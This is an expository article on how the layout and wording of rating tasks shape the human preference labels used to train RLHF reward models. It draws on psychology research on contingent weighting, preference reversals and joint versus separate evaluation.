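# How the presentation of rating tasks changes human feedback labels

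## Labels, reward models and what an annotator sees

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of its output. An annotator, who may be a hired contractor or an ordinary user of a chat product, reads a prompt and one or more responses, then records a judgment, called a label, such as a score or a choice of the better response. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many of these labels to predict how people would rate a response. They then train the language model to write responses with high predicted ratings.

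Annotators see a response on a screen, alone or beside another, sometimes with a list of criteria, above a worded question and a row of buttons. The presentation format is everything about the rating task except the outputs themselves. Psychologists have long known, mostly from studies of gambles and consumer choices, that the way a preference is asked for can change how much each quality of an option counts (contingent weighting), and that people often form a preference during the task instead of recalling one (constructed preference). Researchers have more recently begun to ask whether the same happens when people judge AI outputs, and whether the effect is strong enough to change what a reward model learns. There is much less evidence on these questions.

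### From judgments to a reward

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow users' requests. Second, they collect labels and fit the reward model to them. Third, they have the language model write many responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards responses that score higher. People's judgments enter only at the second step. In the third, the reward model scores responses that no annotator has seen, so any habit it has picked up from the labels can recur in those scores.

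Developers rely on human judgments because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two poems they prefer, even if they couldn't write either. In *Preference Data*, the book's chapter on collecting labels, Lambert points out that such a label is relative. The chosen response only has to be better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong.

To turn choices into a reward, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a hidden strength $p > 0$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B at $p_A/(p_A + p_B)$. With each strength written as $p = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward, this becomes

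$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The predicted probability depends only on the difference in reward, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

To fit the reward model, developers compute a loss for each labeled pair, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. The loss is small when the model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one and large when it ranks them the wrong way round. The developers adjust the model's parameters to make the average loss over all pairs as low as they can. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into a single number.

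A simpler version of the formula makes it possible to talk about what moves that number. Suppose the responses differ on a few attributes, such as accuracy, level of detail and length, and let the reward be a weighted sum of them:

$$r = \sum_k w_k a_k, \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \,\big[a_k(A) - a_k(B)\big]\Big).$$

Here $a_k$ is the amount of attribute $k$ in a response, and the weight $w_k$ is how strongly a difference in that attribute moves the label. *Reward Model Training Demo*, a university teaching page, lets students watch this kind of reward model learn. The labels come from a hidden rule that weights correctness and safety more heavily than verbosity, and the model adjusts its own weights to fit the labels.

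For example, two answers to a factual question might be scored on a ten-point scale, with answer A getting 8 for accuracy and 4 for detail, and answer B getting 6 for accuracy and 9 for detail. If accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and detail a weight of 0.2, the rewards are 5.6 for A and 5.4 for B, and an annotator picks A with probability σ(0.2), or 55%. If the weights are instead 0.4 and 0.3, the rewards become 4.4 and 5.1, and the probability of picking A falls to σ(−0.7), or 33%. The majority label switches to B, the more detailed but less accurate answer, even though neither answer has changed.

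These weights are inferred from labels or from the reward model's scores, and a working reward model does not contain them as a list. They are rough where attributes are correlated, as detail and length usually are, but they are good enough to state the problem. The standard formula includes the prompt and the responses but not the presentation format, so any effect the format had on the judgment ends up in the reward. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on the same subject, lists the annotator's interface among the things that a reward model compresses into one number, along with tone, length, taste and the annotator's culture.

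### The common formats

The simplest format is a side-by-side choice. ChatGPT has at times shown users two responses to one prompt and asked them to pick one. Arena, a public site for comparing models, uses the same format but adds a button for a tie. In an early interface at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, annotators held a conversation with the model, chose between two candidate replies, and could add notes and an overall rating of the conversation.

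In a graded choice, the annotator also records how much better one response is. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through "A better", "tie" and "B better" to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so an annotator who sees no difference must still favor one response. Lambert notes that developers commonly discard the grades afterwards and keep only which response won. "Slightly better" and "far better" then have the same effect on the reward model's training.

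When annotators score responses one at a time, for example from 1 to 5, they see no comparison on the screen. Developers can build comparisons for training later by pairing the highest-scoring response to a prompt with a randomly drawn lower-scoring one, as the makers of the UltraFeedback dataset did. Lambert illustrates the two styles in the lecture with made-up labels. One annotator gives 4 out of 5 to a sentence that names Paris as the capital of France and mentions the Eiffel Tower. Another compares the bare answer "Paris." with a version that adds that the city has been the capital since 987, and prefers the longer one. Anyone can see that the longer answer contains more information, but checking the date takes some knowledge of French history.

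A thumbs up or down is the smallest label, one bit about one response, and it is common in products. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, studied ChatGPT's feedback features as of May 2023. Clicking either thumb opened a text box with a few checkboxes that roughly matched the criteria "helpful, honest and harmless", and users who had a response regenerated could mark the new one as better, worse or the same. They conclude from a survey of 526 people and an analysis of the interface that these features encourage quick, frequent feedback about performance and discourage discussion among users. They did not compare alternative layouts, so this is an interpretation of the design, not a measured effect on labels. The design still matters for training because OpenAI used reports of non-factual answers from ChatGPT's interface, along with other labelled comparisons, to train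 reward models that reduced false statements in GPT-4.

Some projects collect a separate score for each attribute. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on models that handle images as well as text, explicitly instructs annotators to score helpfulness from 0 to 3 without considering safety, so an unhelpful refusal gets a low score even if it is prudent. Annotators who choose between two responses side by side decide for themselves how to weigh helpfulness against safety, whereas with separate scores the developers decide this when they combine the numbers. The instruction also assumes that people can ignore one attribute on request, which may be false.

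Lambert calls the design of rating interfaces "more of an art than a science" and says that the effect of subtle changes is not well studied. For example, he says users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast, even though they also want their answer sooner. The lack of research is partly due to cost. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues observe in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that researchers on reward learning often use synthetic feedback because studies with real people are costly and complicated. A simulated annotator does not react to a layout unless someone programs it to. Secrecy also contributes. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and an account of the methods behind it.

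### Procedure invariance

Developers who mix labels from several formats assume that equivalent ways of asking for a preference give the same ordering, an assumption decision theorists call procedure invariance. If a person scores A above B, she should also choose A over B when she sees them together. The UltraFeedback recipe relies on this assumption for every pair it builds, because it treats a difference between two scores as though someone had made a choice.

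Suppose that, for the two answers in the numerical example, format 1 produces the weights 0.6 and 0.2, under which 55% of labels favour A, and format 2 produces 0.4 and 0.3, under which 33% do. If half the labels come from each format, 44% favour A, and a reward model that matches them ranks B higher. If nine tenths come from format 1, 53% favour A, and the model ranks A higher. The ranking then depends on how many labels the developers happened to buy in each format, even though that number reflects no one's preference between the answers.

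There are good reasons to doubt the assumption that annotators hold a preference about each response and that the rating task captures it. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites a classic survey finding that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television and whether it should "allow" them, although not allowing them means forbidding them. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual RLHF pipeline relies on this assumption, and that a real preference should stay the same when the question is asked in an equivalent way. They point to preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher rating. They also concede that many RLHF tasks probably satisfy the assumption well enough, especially when the responses clearly differ in quality. On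 that view, the risk is in close calls and value-laden questions, where an annotator has several legitimate considerations to balance and no settled answer.

Survey researchers have worked on these problems for decades, and some now regard RLHF as part of their field. In *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) compare the labelling screen to a web survey, since both present a prompt and a closed set of answers to a person who may or may not read the instructions. The comparison is limited because a survey asks people many different questions, mostly about themselves, while an annotator answers the same question about texts hundreds of times. Still, survey designers may spend weeks testing a question on a few people before using it in a survey, and Eckman and colleagues recommend the same for labelling tasks.

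In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) describe RLHF as a hybrid of survey research, since it collects and aggregates human judgments, and content moderation, since it determines which outputs a model may produce. They find that current practice falls short as survey research in four respects: construct validity (whether the question measures the quality it is meant to measure), the definition of the population whose views count, the aggregation of answers, and their interpretation. Construct validity bears most directly on presentation. Companies instruct raters beforehand in what counts as good behaviour, then filter or collapse the disagreements that remain. The argument includes a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017, which is a sound way to find out what a company discloses about its instructions and raters but cannot show how many labels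 a better-designed rating task would have changed.

### Four ways a format can change a label

Eckman and colleagues use a model from survey research in which a person answers a question in four steps. She works out what the question means, recalls relevant information, combines it into an answer, and maps that answer onto the options provided. The format of a rating task can interfere with any of these steps, and the consequences for a reward model differ a good deal depending on which step it affects.

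The presentation of a task can give the annotator information. A note beside answer A saying that one of its dates is wrong lowers her estimate of its accuracy but doesn't change how much accuracy matters to her. If her estimate drops from 8 to 5, the original weights of 0.6 and 0.2 give A a reward of 3.8, compared with 5.4 for the other answer, and the chance that she picks A falls from 55% to 17%.

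The presentation of a rating task can change how much weight annotators give to different features of a response. When two responses appear side by side, an extra paragraph in one may draw the annotator's attention and count for more than if she had scored each response alone, even though she has the same information about them either way. The wording of a rubric can also shift these weights. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, and a rubric that encourages the first reading makes detail count for more.

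The presentation of a rating task can change how people use the response scale. An annotator who reserves 5 for perfection would give two answers a 4 each on a five-point scale, but a 78 and a 75 on a 100-point slider, even though her opinion of each answer is the same.

Presentation can also add random error, as when an annotator near the end of a long session skims long responses and chooses almost at random. In the Bradley-Terry model, such error shrinks all the weights roughly in proportion. With weights of 0.3 for accuracy and 0.1 for detail, the probability of choosing A is 52%, which is closer to chance, but accuracy still counts three times as much as detail.

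Collecting more labels reduces only random error. Differences in how annotators use the scale require adjusting the scores or comparing only ratings from the same annotator. If the presentation changes labels by giving annotators new information, the change is usually welcome as long as the information is true. A shift in the weights annotators give to different criteria is harder to handle, because nobody can tell from the labels alone which weights the reward model should learn.

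Real formats mix these effects. For example, some labelling tools show a suggested answer for the annotator to confirm or correct, which gives them information but also lets them skip checking. Eckman and colleagues report that this saves time but that annotators may come to trust the suggestions too much and miss errors. Shortcuts can also bias the labels in one direction, as when an annotator always clicks the left-hand response. Randomising which response appears on the left turns that bias into noise.

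A single pair of responses rarely shows whether annotators changed their beliefs about the answers or the weights they give to accuracy and detail. The note about the wrong date and the change of weights both moved the majority from A to B. To distinguish the two effects, a researcher has to either ask annotators how accurate they think each answer is, or keep the available information fixed and collect choices over many pairs in which accuracy and detail vary independently.

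## Choosing versus matching: the origin of contingent weighting

*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compares two tasks that give people the same information but ask them to do different things with it. In choice, people pick the option they prefer. In matching, one number is missing, and people fill in the value that would make the two options equally attractive. If procedure invariance holds, both tasks should reveal the same trade-off between the attributes.

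### The road-safety problem

The best-known problem in the paper concerns traffic deaths in Israel, then about 600 a year. Programme X would reduce them to 500 for $55 million, and Programme Y would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. When people had to choose, 67% picked X, which saves more lives but costs more per life saved.

Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four numbers left blank. If the cost of X is missing and a respondent writes 40 million, she regards X at that cost as exactly as good as Y at 12 million. At its real cost of 55 million, X must then be worse than Y, so her answer implies that she would choose Y. The researchers inferred choices from the matching answers in this way, and only 4% of them favoured X.

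The two tasks imply different prices for avoiding a casualty. X avoids 70 more casualties than Y and costs 43 million dollars more, or about 614,000 dollars per additional casualty avoided. Two thirds of the choosers picked X, which means they were willing to pay at least that much. The respondent who wrote 40 million would pay an extra 28 million for the same 70 casualties, or 400,000 dollars each, and nearly everyone in the matching groups gave an answer that implied a price below 614,000. The 614,000 dollar figure is only a bound, since someone who picks X might be willing to pay 700,000 dollars per casualty or 7 million.

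The respondent may also have reached her 40 million without thinking about the value of a life. Y saves 30 people for 12 million dollars, or 400,000 each, and at that rate saving 100 people with X should cost 40 million. This is a sensible way to fill in a missing cost, but someone choosing between X and Y doesn't need to calculate one and can pick X simply because fewer people die.

Different people did the two tasks, so the result doesn't show that any individual contradicted herself, but a gap of 63 percentage points is hard to attribute to differences between the groups. Slovic had found a similar pattern within individuals in 1975, using pairs such as typists described by speed and accuracy, or baseball players described by batting average and home runs. Participants first adjusted the pairs until the two options were equal in value, then chose between them in a later session. If the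 options were equal, the choices should have split at random, but people tended to pick the option that was better on the more important attribute. Slovic wrote in his 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, that Tversky saw this result as the beginning of a general theory of how the response task affects preferences.

### Weights that depend on the task

The theory keeps the weighted sum but allows the weights to differ between tasks. Let $u_1$ be the value of an option on the more important attribute and $u_2$ its value on the other. In task $t$, the overall value of option A is

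$$V_t(A) = \alpha_t\, u_1(A) + \beta_t\, u_2(A), \qquad t = c \text{ (choice) or } m \text{ (matching)}.$$

The values $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the same in both tasks, and only the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change. Procedure invariance is the special case in which the ratio of the weights is the same for choice and matching. Tversky and colleagues proposed instead that

$$\frac{\alpha_c}{\beta_c} > \frac{\alpha_m}{\beta_m}.$$

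According to the prominence hypothesis, the more important attribute gets more weight in choice than in matching. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, because doubling both leaves every ordering unchanged.

In the road-safety problem, $\alpha_t$ is the weight on casualties avoided and $\beta_t$ is the weight on millions of dollars saved. X is preferred to Y when $70\alpha_t > 43\beta_t$, or $\alpha_t/\beta_t > 0.614$. This ratio is the value placed on avoiding one casualty, in millions of dollars. It was above 0.614 for 67% of the choosers and 4% of the matchers.

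The inequality gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and it yields a testable prediction only if researchers know beforehand which attribute people consider more important. For road safety, Tversky and colleagues presumed that it was casualties, which few would dispute. It is much less obvious whether accuracy or clarity matters more in an explanation written for a child.

Tversky and colleagues attributed the effect to people thinking differently in the two tasks. Choice only requires an ordering, so people can pick the option that is better on the most important attribute. This is easier than working out a trade-off, and easier to justify to oneself and to others. Matching requires a number, so people have to consider how much of one attribute makes up for the other. Fischer and Hawkins (1993) later called this principle strategy compatibility, meaning that a qualitative task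 encourages qualitative reasoning and a quantitative task encourages calculation.

If people switch strategies, their "weights" only summarise what they did. A person who always picks the programme with fewer casualties would still pick X if it cost 500 million dollars, while a person who gives casualties a larger weight would switch to Y once X cost enough. The 67% who chose X could have been people of either kind. To find out, a researcher would have to vary the cost over many pairs and see whether the choices change.

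### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The theory also had to explain an older result about gambles. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired safe bets with long shots of about the same expected value. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants first chose between the bets in each pair, and later saw each bet alone and put a price on it.

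Earlier work by the same two psychologists suggested that probabilities mostly determine choices while payoffs mostly determine prices. They therefore predicted that many people would choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. The table gives the share of all responses that showed this reversal and the share that showed the opposite one.

| Experiment | Participants and task | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
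|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 students, selling prices, imaginary payoffs | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 66 students, buying prices, imaginary payoffs | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 14 students, selling prices, real payoffs | 32.1% | 4.8% |

People chose the safe bet about half the time. When they did, they still put a higher price on the long shot 83% of the time in the first experiment, 51% in the second and 56% in the third. These reversals were less common with buying prices because people ask more to sell a bet than they would pay to buy it, and this gap was largest for long shots. In the first experiment, the average selling price of a long shot was $3.56 above its expected value.

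The second experiment used 49 pairs with varied payoffs, so Lichtenstein and Slovic could see which attributes affected choices and which affected prices. The more the long shot's possible loss exceeded the safe bet's, the more people chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82 across pairs), but this difference had no effect on the relative prices. The ratio of the two prizes correlated at 0.55 with how many people priced the long shot higher, but at −0.03 with how many chose the safe bet. These correlations are more direct evidence of task-dependent weights than the reversals themselves, because they show the influence of individual attributes changing with the task.

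Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the prices by anchoring and adjustment. A person pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount she could win, which is already in dollars, and lowers it, usually too little, to allow for the odds and the possible loss. Choice has no such natural starting point. Adjusting too little hardly matters for a 99% chance of 4 dollars, which needs almost no adjustment, but it leaves the price of a 33% chance of 16 dollars far too high. One participant defended his price for a long shot by noting that it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was only 7 in 36, much lower than one half, he said he hadn't been thinking of the odds.

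### Economists try to remove the effect

Reversals threatened a basic assumption of economics, that people rank their options and act on that ranking. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They built the experiments around thirteen possible explanations that would make the finding irrelevant to their field. For example, participants might not have tried hard because little money was at stake, might have been forced to state a preference they didn't have, or might have asked high prices out of a habit of bargaining. They might also have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists.

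Grether and Plott offered real incentives, allowed people to say that they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks and ran the sessions as economists, but the reversals remained. Among participants who chose the safe bet, 56% priced the long shot higher when their answers did not affect their pay, and 70% did when their answers affected it. These results support the conclusion that incentives did not remove the effect, but they don't establish that incentives strengthen it, which some economists have since inferred. The percentages are shares of the people who chose the safe bet, so they can rise because fewer people choose that bet, without any increase in inconsistency across the whole group.

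Slovic's review describes a 1982 study by Reilly in which the money at risk lay on a desk in front of the participant. Reversals became somewhat less common but did not go away. They disappeared in market experiments by Chu and Chu (1990) and by Cox and Grether (1994), where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent. In ordinary judgment tasks, by contrast, people lose nothing when two of their answers conflict, and they rarely find out about the conflict.

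### The pull of matching units

In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman worked out what causes reversals by adding a cash option to the design. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at 4 dollars and the long shot at 10. The experimenters also ask her to choose between each bet and 7 dollars in cash. If she prefers the cash to the long shot, she has overpriced the long shot, since she asked 10 dollars for it but would rather have 7. If she prefers the safe bet to the cash, she has underpriced the safe bet. If she prefers the long shot to the cash and the cash to the safe bet, her choices are circular, since she has already chosen the safe bet over the long shot.

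Only 10% of the reversals involved circular choices. The other 90% came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, and overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two thirds of all reversals. So most people who reversed were consistent until they had to name a price. "Overpricing" here means that people priced the long shot higher than their choices implied, not that the choices were right and the prices wrong. Which of the two is right affects which format a reward model should learn from.

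Scale compatibility, the hypothesis that an attribute gains weight when it shares units with the response, predicts the overpricing of large prizes. Shared units might have this effect because converting a probability into a dollar amount takes extra mental work and introduces error, which may reduce the probability's influence, and because a request for a dollar amount draws attention to whatever is already in dollars. When Slovic, Griffin and Tversky replaced the cash prizes with non-cash ones, such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to all the cinemas in town, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The remaining reversals suggest that shared units are only part of the explanation. Some of them could result from people preferring the likelier win when they choose between bets, as the prominence hypothesis predicts.

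Preference reversals also occur without risk. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. When choosing, 74% took the earlier payment, but 75% named a higher immediate cash equivalent for the later one. Schkade and Johnson (1989) recorded how long people looked at each piece of information on a computer screen. Participants whose preferences reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while the others showed little difference. Attention therefore shifted along with the weights, but these recordings alone don't show which caused the other.

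Prominence and scale compatibility can reinforce or counteract each other. In the road-safety problem, a respondent who fills in a missing cost answers in dollars, which should increase the weight of cost and widen the gap between matching and choice. Filling in the number of casualties instead should increase the weight of casualties and narrow the gap. A researcher who finds a difference between two tasks therefore needs to check the units of the response as well as whether the task calls for a choice or a number.

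In the early studies of gambles, ratings of attractiveness behaved like choices. Both mainly followed the probabilities, while prices followed the payoffs. The prominence hypothesis predicts instead that ratings should differ from choices, if rating scales are grouped with matching, as Tversky and colleagues did because both require a quantity. Scale compatibility fits the results better, because neither a rating nor a choice is in dollars. Researchers therefore can't use the gap between choosing and matching in the road-safety problem to predict how much an annotator's choices will differ from her scores from 1 to 5, and have to compare those two formats directly.

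### Could it be error, or a different rule?

The simplest rival explanation is that people have one preference and sometimes report it wrongly. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a version of this. They supposed that a person truly prefers the safe bet with probability $p$, and that she reports the opposite of her preference with one error rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let $a$ be the share of responses in which the safe bet won in both tasks, $d$ the share in which the long shot won in both, $b$ the share of predicted reversals and $c$ the share of opposite reversals. The model then requires

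$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d) - (b+c)}.$$

The left-hand side is at most 0.25. In the data from the three experiments, the right-hand side is between 0.27 and 0.32, so no value of $p$ fits. With the closest value, $p = 0.5$, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but their rates in the first experiment were 42.5% and 3.1%.

This lopsided pattern is slightly less decisive than it looks, because it can arise whenever people have a clear tendency in one task and guess in the other. If people had chosen between the bets by tossing a coin, but had priced the long shot higher 88% of the time, as they did in the first experiment, predicted reversals would make up 44% of responses and opposite reversals 6%, which is close to what happened.

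The better evidence against error is that participants were not guessing. On a four-point scale from "slight" to "very strong", their average strength of preference was 2.94, and it was as high when they reversed as when they were consistent. Their choices also followed the possible losses closely, which random choices would not. Lichtenstein and Slovic separately published a transcript of one interview from the third experiment, in which a student had chosen the safe bet over the long shot on all three occasions. He priced the safe bet at 400 points every time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550, a reversal too consistent to come from occasional slips.

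Error may still explain part of the effect. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to both the response task and random variation in choice. This seems reasonable, because random variation affects how often reversals appear even where it isn't their main cause. The raw number of reversals is therefore a poor measure of how much the weights have changed.

Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) accept that the task matters but dispute that it changes the weights. In three experiments they asked people to rate the attractiveness of gambles and to state buying prices for them. The task changed how people ranked the gambles, but it made little difference to the ranking whether the surrounding gambles had mostly low or mostly high expected values. They report that their data were inconsistent with contingent weighting. They propose that people combine the same information by a different rule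 in each task, adding when they rate and multiplying when they price.

A person's ranking of two options can reverse between tasks just because she combines their attributes by a different rule. Suppose one gamble has a 0.9 chance of a prize worth 0.2 to her, and another has a 0.25 chance of a prize worth 0.8. If she adds the two numbers when she rates the gambles but multiplies them when she prices them, the likelier prize comes out ahead in her ratings, 1.10 to 1.05, and the larger prize in her prices, 0.20 to 0.18. She values the prizes and judges the chances the same way in both tasks. But a researcher who fitted a weighted sum to her ratings and another to her prices would find different weights, and might conclude that she cares more about money when asked for a price. Attribute weights therefore usefully describe how responses change between tasks, but they aren't enough to identify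 the mental process behind the change.

### Preferences made during the task

In a 1995 review, Slovic goes further and argues that people often have no master list of preferences to consult, so they construct a preference on the spot. He opens with a story about three baseball umpires, which Tversky and Thaler had used in 1990. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic agrees with the third. He suggests that people may construct a preference by starting from a convenient number and adjusting it, relying on the most important attribute, or ignoring whatever the options have in common.

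The more traditional view is that people have values and report them imperfectly. An answer then consists of a true value, a bias that depends on the task, and random error. Repeating the question averages out the random error, and if the biases can be measured and subtracted, answers from all the tasks should agree. If people instead construct their preferences as they answer, repeating the question still gives a better estimate of what they say in that task, but there is no reason to expect the corrected answers to agree across tasks, because the tasks don't measure the same quantity.

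Reversals alone can't settle the matter, because a stable preference combined with a habit of overpricing large prizes would produce most of the data on bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews after their third experiment are open to both readings too. The researchers explained the inconsistency to eleven participants who had reversed and, where necessary, described how it could cost the participants money. The student in the transcript, for example, could buy the long shot for the 550 points he said it was worth, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and sell that back for 400, losing 150 points without playing either bet. Six participants changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more only after hearing about such a trade, and two refused. The nine who changed an answer may have noticed a mistake about what they really wanted, or they may have formed a new preference under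 pressure from an increasingly directive interviewer.

Some participants did describe their thinking in terms that fit construction. One said he was using "two different models" for choosing and for pricing and would not change either. Another said his assessment of the long shot changed when he saw it alone, because he was no longer comparing it with anything. Later researchers studied this effect as the difference between joint and separate evaluation.

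The case that people construct their preferences is stronger where they have had little practice, and Slovic confines his claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Irwin, Slovic, Lichtenstein and McClelland (1993) asked people to compare an improvement in air quality with an upgraded computer, and 41% of respondents chose the cleaner air but put a higher cash value on the computer. The researchers had predicted this reversal because choosing calls for good reasons, and cleaner air has nobler ones, while computers have familiar prices. Most people have never bought cleaner air, so they probably had no price for it to recall.

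Slovic doesn't conclude that such answers are worthless. He cites a proposal he made with Gregory and Lichtenstein for surveys that put a monetary value on the environment. The interviewer would take respondents through the separate attributes and help them decide how to trade one against another, instead of asking for one overall figure. The designers of such a survey would work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". They would share responsibility for the resulting values and have to defend the procedure itself, because there would be no earlier preference to check the answers against.

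## Options seen together or alone, and attributes shown or hidden

In the experiments on bets, people who chose saw both bets, while people who set a price saw only one, so the groups differed both in the kind of answer they gave and in how the options appeared. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) calls the first the evaluation scale and the second the evaluation mode. In joint evaluation people judge options side by side, and in separate evaluation they judge each without seeing the other. A choice always requires joint evaluation, so comparing choices with prices can't isolate the effect of seeing the options together. Hsee avoided this problem by asking for a price in both modes.

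### Dictionaries, programmers and dinner plates

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were music majors planning to spend between $10 and $50 on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and said how much they would pay for each. The others saw only one and read that the shop had no other.

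Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the torn one, which had 20,000 entries (p < 0.001). Among students who saw only one, those who saw the intact dictionary offered more, but the evidence for this difference was weaker (p = 0.1). The change between the two modes was also significant (p < 0.001), so the study is good evidence that seeing the dictionaries together changed their relative value. It is only suggestive evidence that students valued the torn one less when they saw it alone.

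A second study in the same paper had a clearer result for separate evaluation. Hsee asked 112 students what salary they would pay a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade point average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 programs and averaged 4.9. Students who saw only one candidate offered much more if it was the one with better grades, while students who saw both offered slightly more to the one with more experience.

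In these cases each option is better in one respect, so either preference could be reasonable. *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) tested two dinnerware sets on clearance sale for which only one preference was reasonable. Both contained eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates in good condition. The larger set also had eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. A buyer could throw away the nine broken pieces and still have everything in the smaller set plus six cups and a saucer. Yet students who saw only the larger set offered about $9 less than students who saw only the smaller one. A similar study used two servings of ice cream, one underfilling a large cup and the other overflowing a small one.

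| Option | Average offer, seen alone | Average offer, seen together |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer, 70 programs, grades 3.0 | $26,800 | $33,200 |
| Programmer, 10 programs, grades 4.9 | $32,700 | $31,200 |
| Dinnerware, 31 intact pieces out of 40 | $23.25 | $32.03 |
| Dinnerware, 24 intact pieces out of 24 | $32.69 | $29.70 |
| Ice cream, 8 oz in a 10 oz cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| Ice cream, 7 oz in a 5 oz cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |

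The students who saw only one dinnerware set could not have knowingly preferred the worse one. Hsee points out that only the experimenter could see that one group's prices conflicted with another's. Developers who collect scores for single responses are in the experimenter's position, because the average scores can put two responses in the wrong order without any annotator contradicting herself.

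### The evaluability hypothesis

Hsee's explanation is that people can know an amount without knowing how good it is. Most students don't know whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. An attribute like this is hard to evaluate without knowing what is typical, or what the best and worst dictionaries offer. People who see one dictionary alone therefore treat its number of entries as roughly neutral, whether it is 10,000 or 20,000. They do know that a torn cover is bad, so their price depends mainly on the cover. When they see both dictionaries together, they can compare the numbers of entries, and the difference starts to affect their prices. The comparison adds little to the effect of the cover, which was already easy to judge. If the difference in entries matters enough to people, the order of the prices reverses.

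The weighted sum can express this with one extra term. Let $v_k(a_k)$ be how good a person thinks the amount $a_k$ is, and let $w_k$ be how much she cares about attribute $k$, so that

$$r = \sum_k w_k\, v_k(a_k).$$

If $v_k$ is flat, a difference in attribute $k$ has no effect on her answer, however large $w_k$ is. Where $v_k$ is a straight line with slope $s_k$, a one-unit difference in attribute $k$ changes $r$ by $w_k s_k$. A researcher who infers weights from labels estimates this product, so a low estimate for accuracy could mean that annotators don't care about accuracy or that they can't tell how accurate a response is.

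Hsee and colleagues tested how the slope depends on what people know. They asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential to succeed in college, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). The applicant had taken a test the students had never heard of, and each student saw only one score. All of them read that the test was a good measure of potential and that higher scores were better, but they differed in what else they knew about it.

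| What students knew about the test | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst score is 1,100 and the best is 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

An extra 300 points on the test raised the rating by 0.71 when students knew only the score, by 2.28 when they also knew the average, and by 5.26 when they knew the range. One sentence giving the range thus made the score count more than seven times as much. Students who knew the average but not the range mostly distinguished only between scores above and below the average.

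If this explanation is right, changing how easy an attribute is to judge should create or remove preference reversals. Hsee did this with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. All 202 students read that lower distortion meant better sound. Some were told nothing else about the ratings. Among them, those who saw only one player offered $212 for the clearer-sounding one and $256 for the larger one, while those who saw both offered $228 and $204. Other students also read that most players on the market had ratings between 0.002% and 0.012%. They offered more for the clearer-sounding player whether they saw one player ($222 against $177) or both ($222 against $186).

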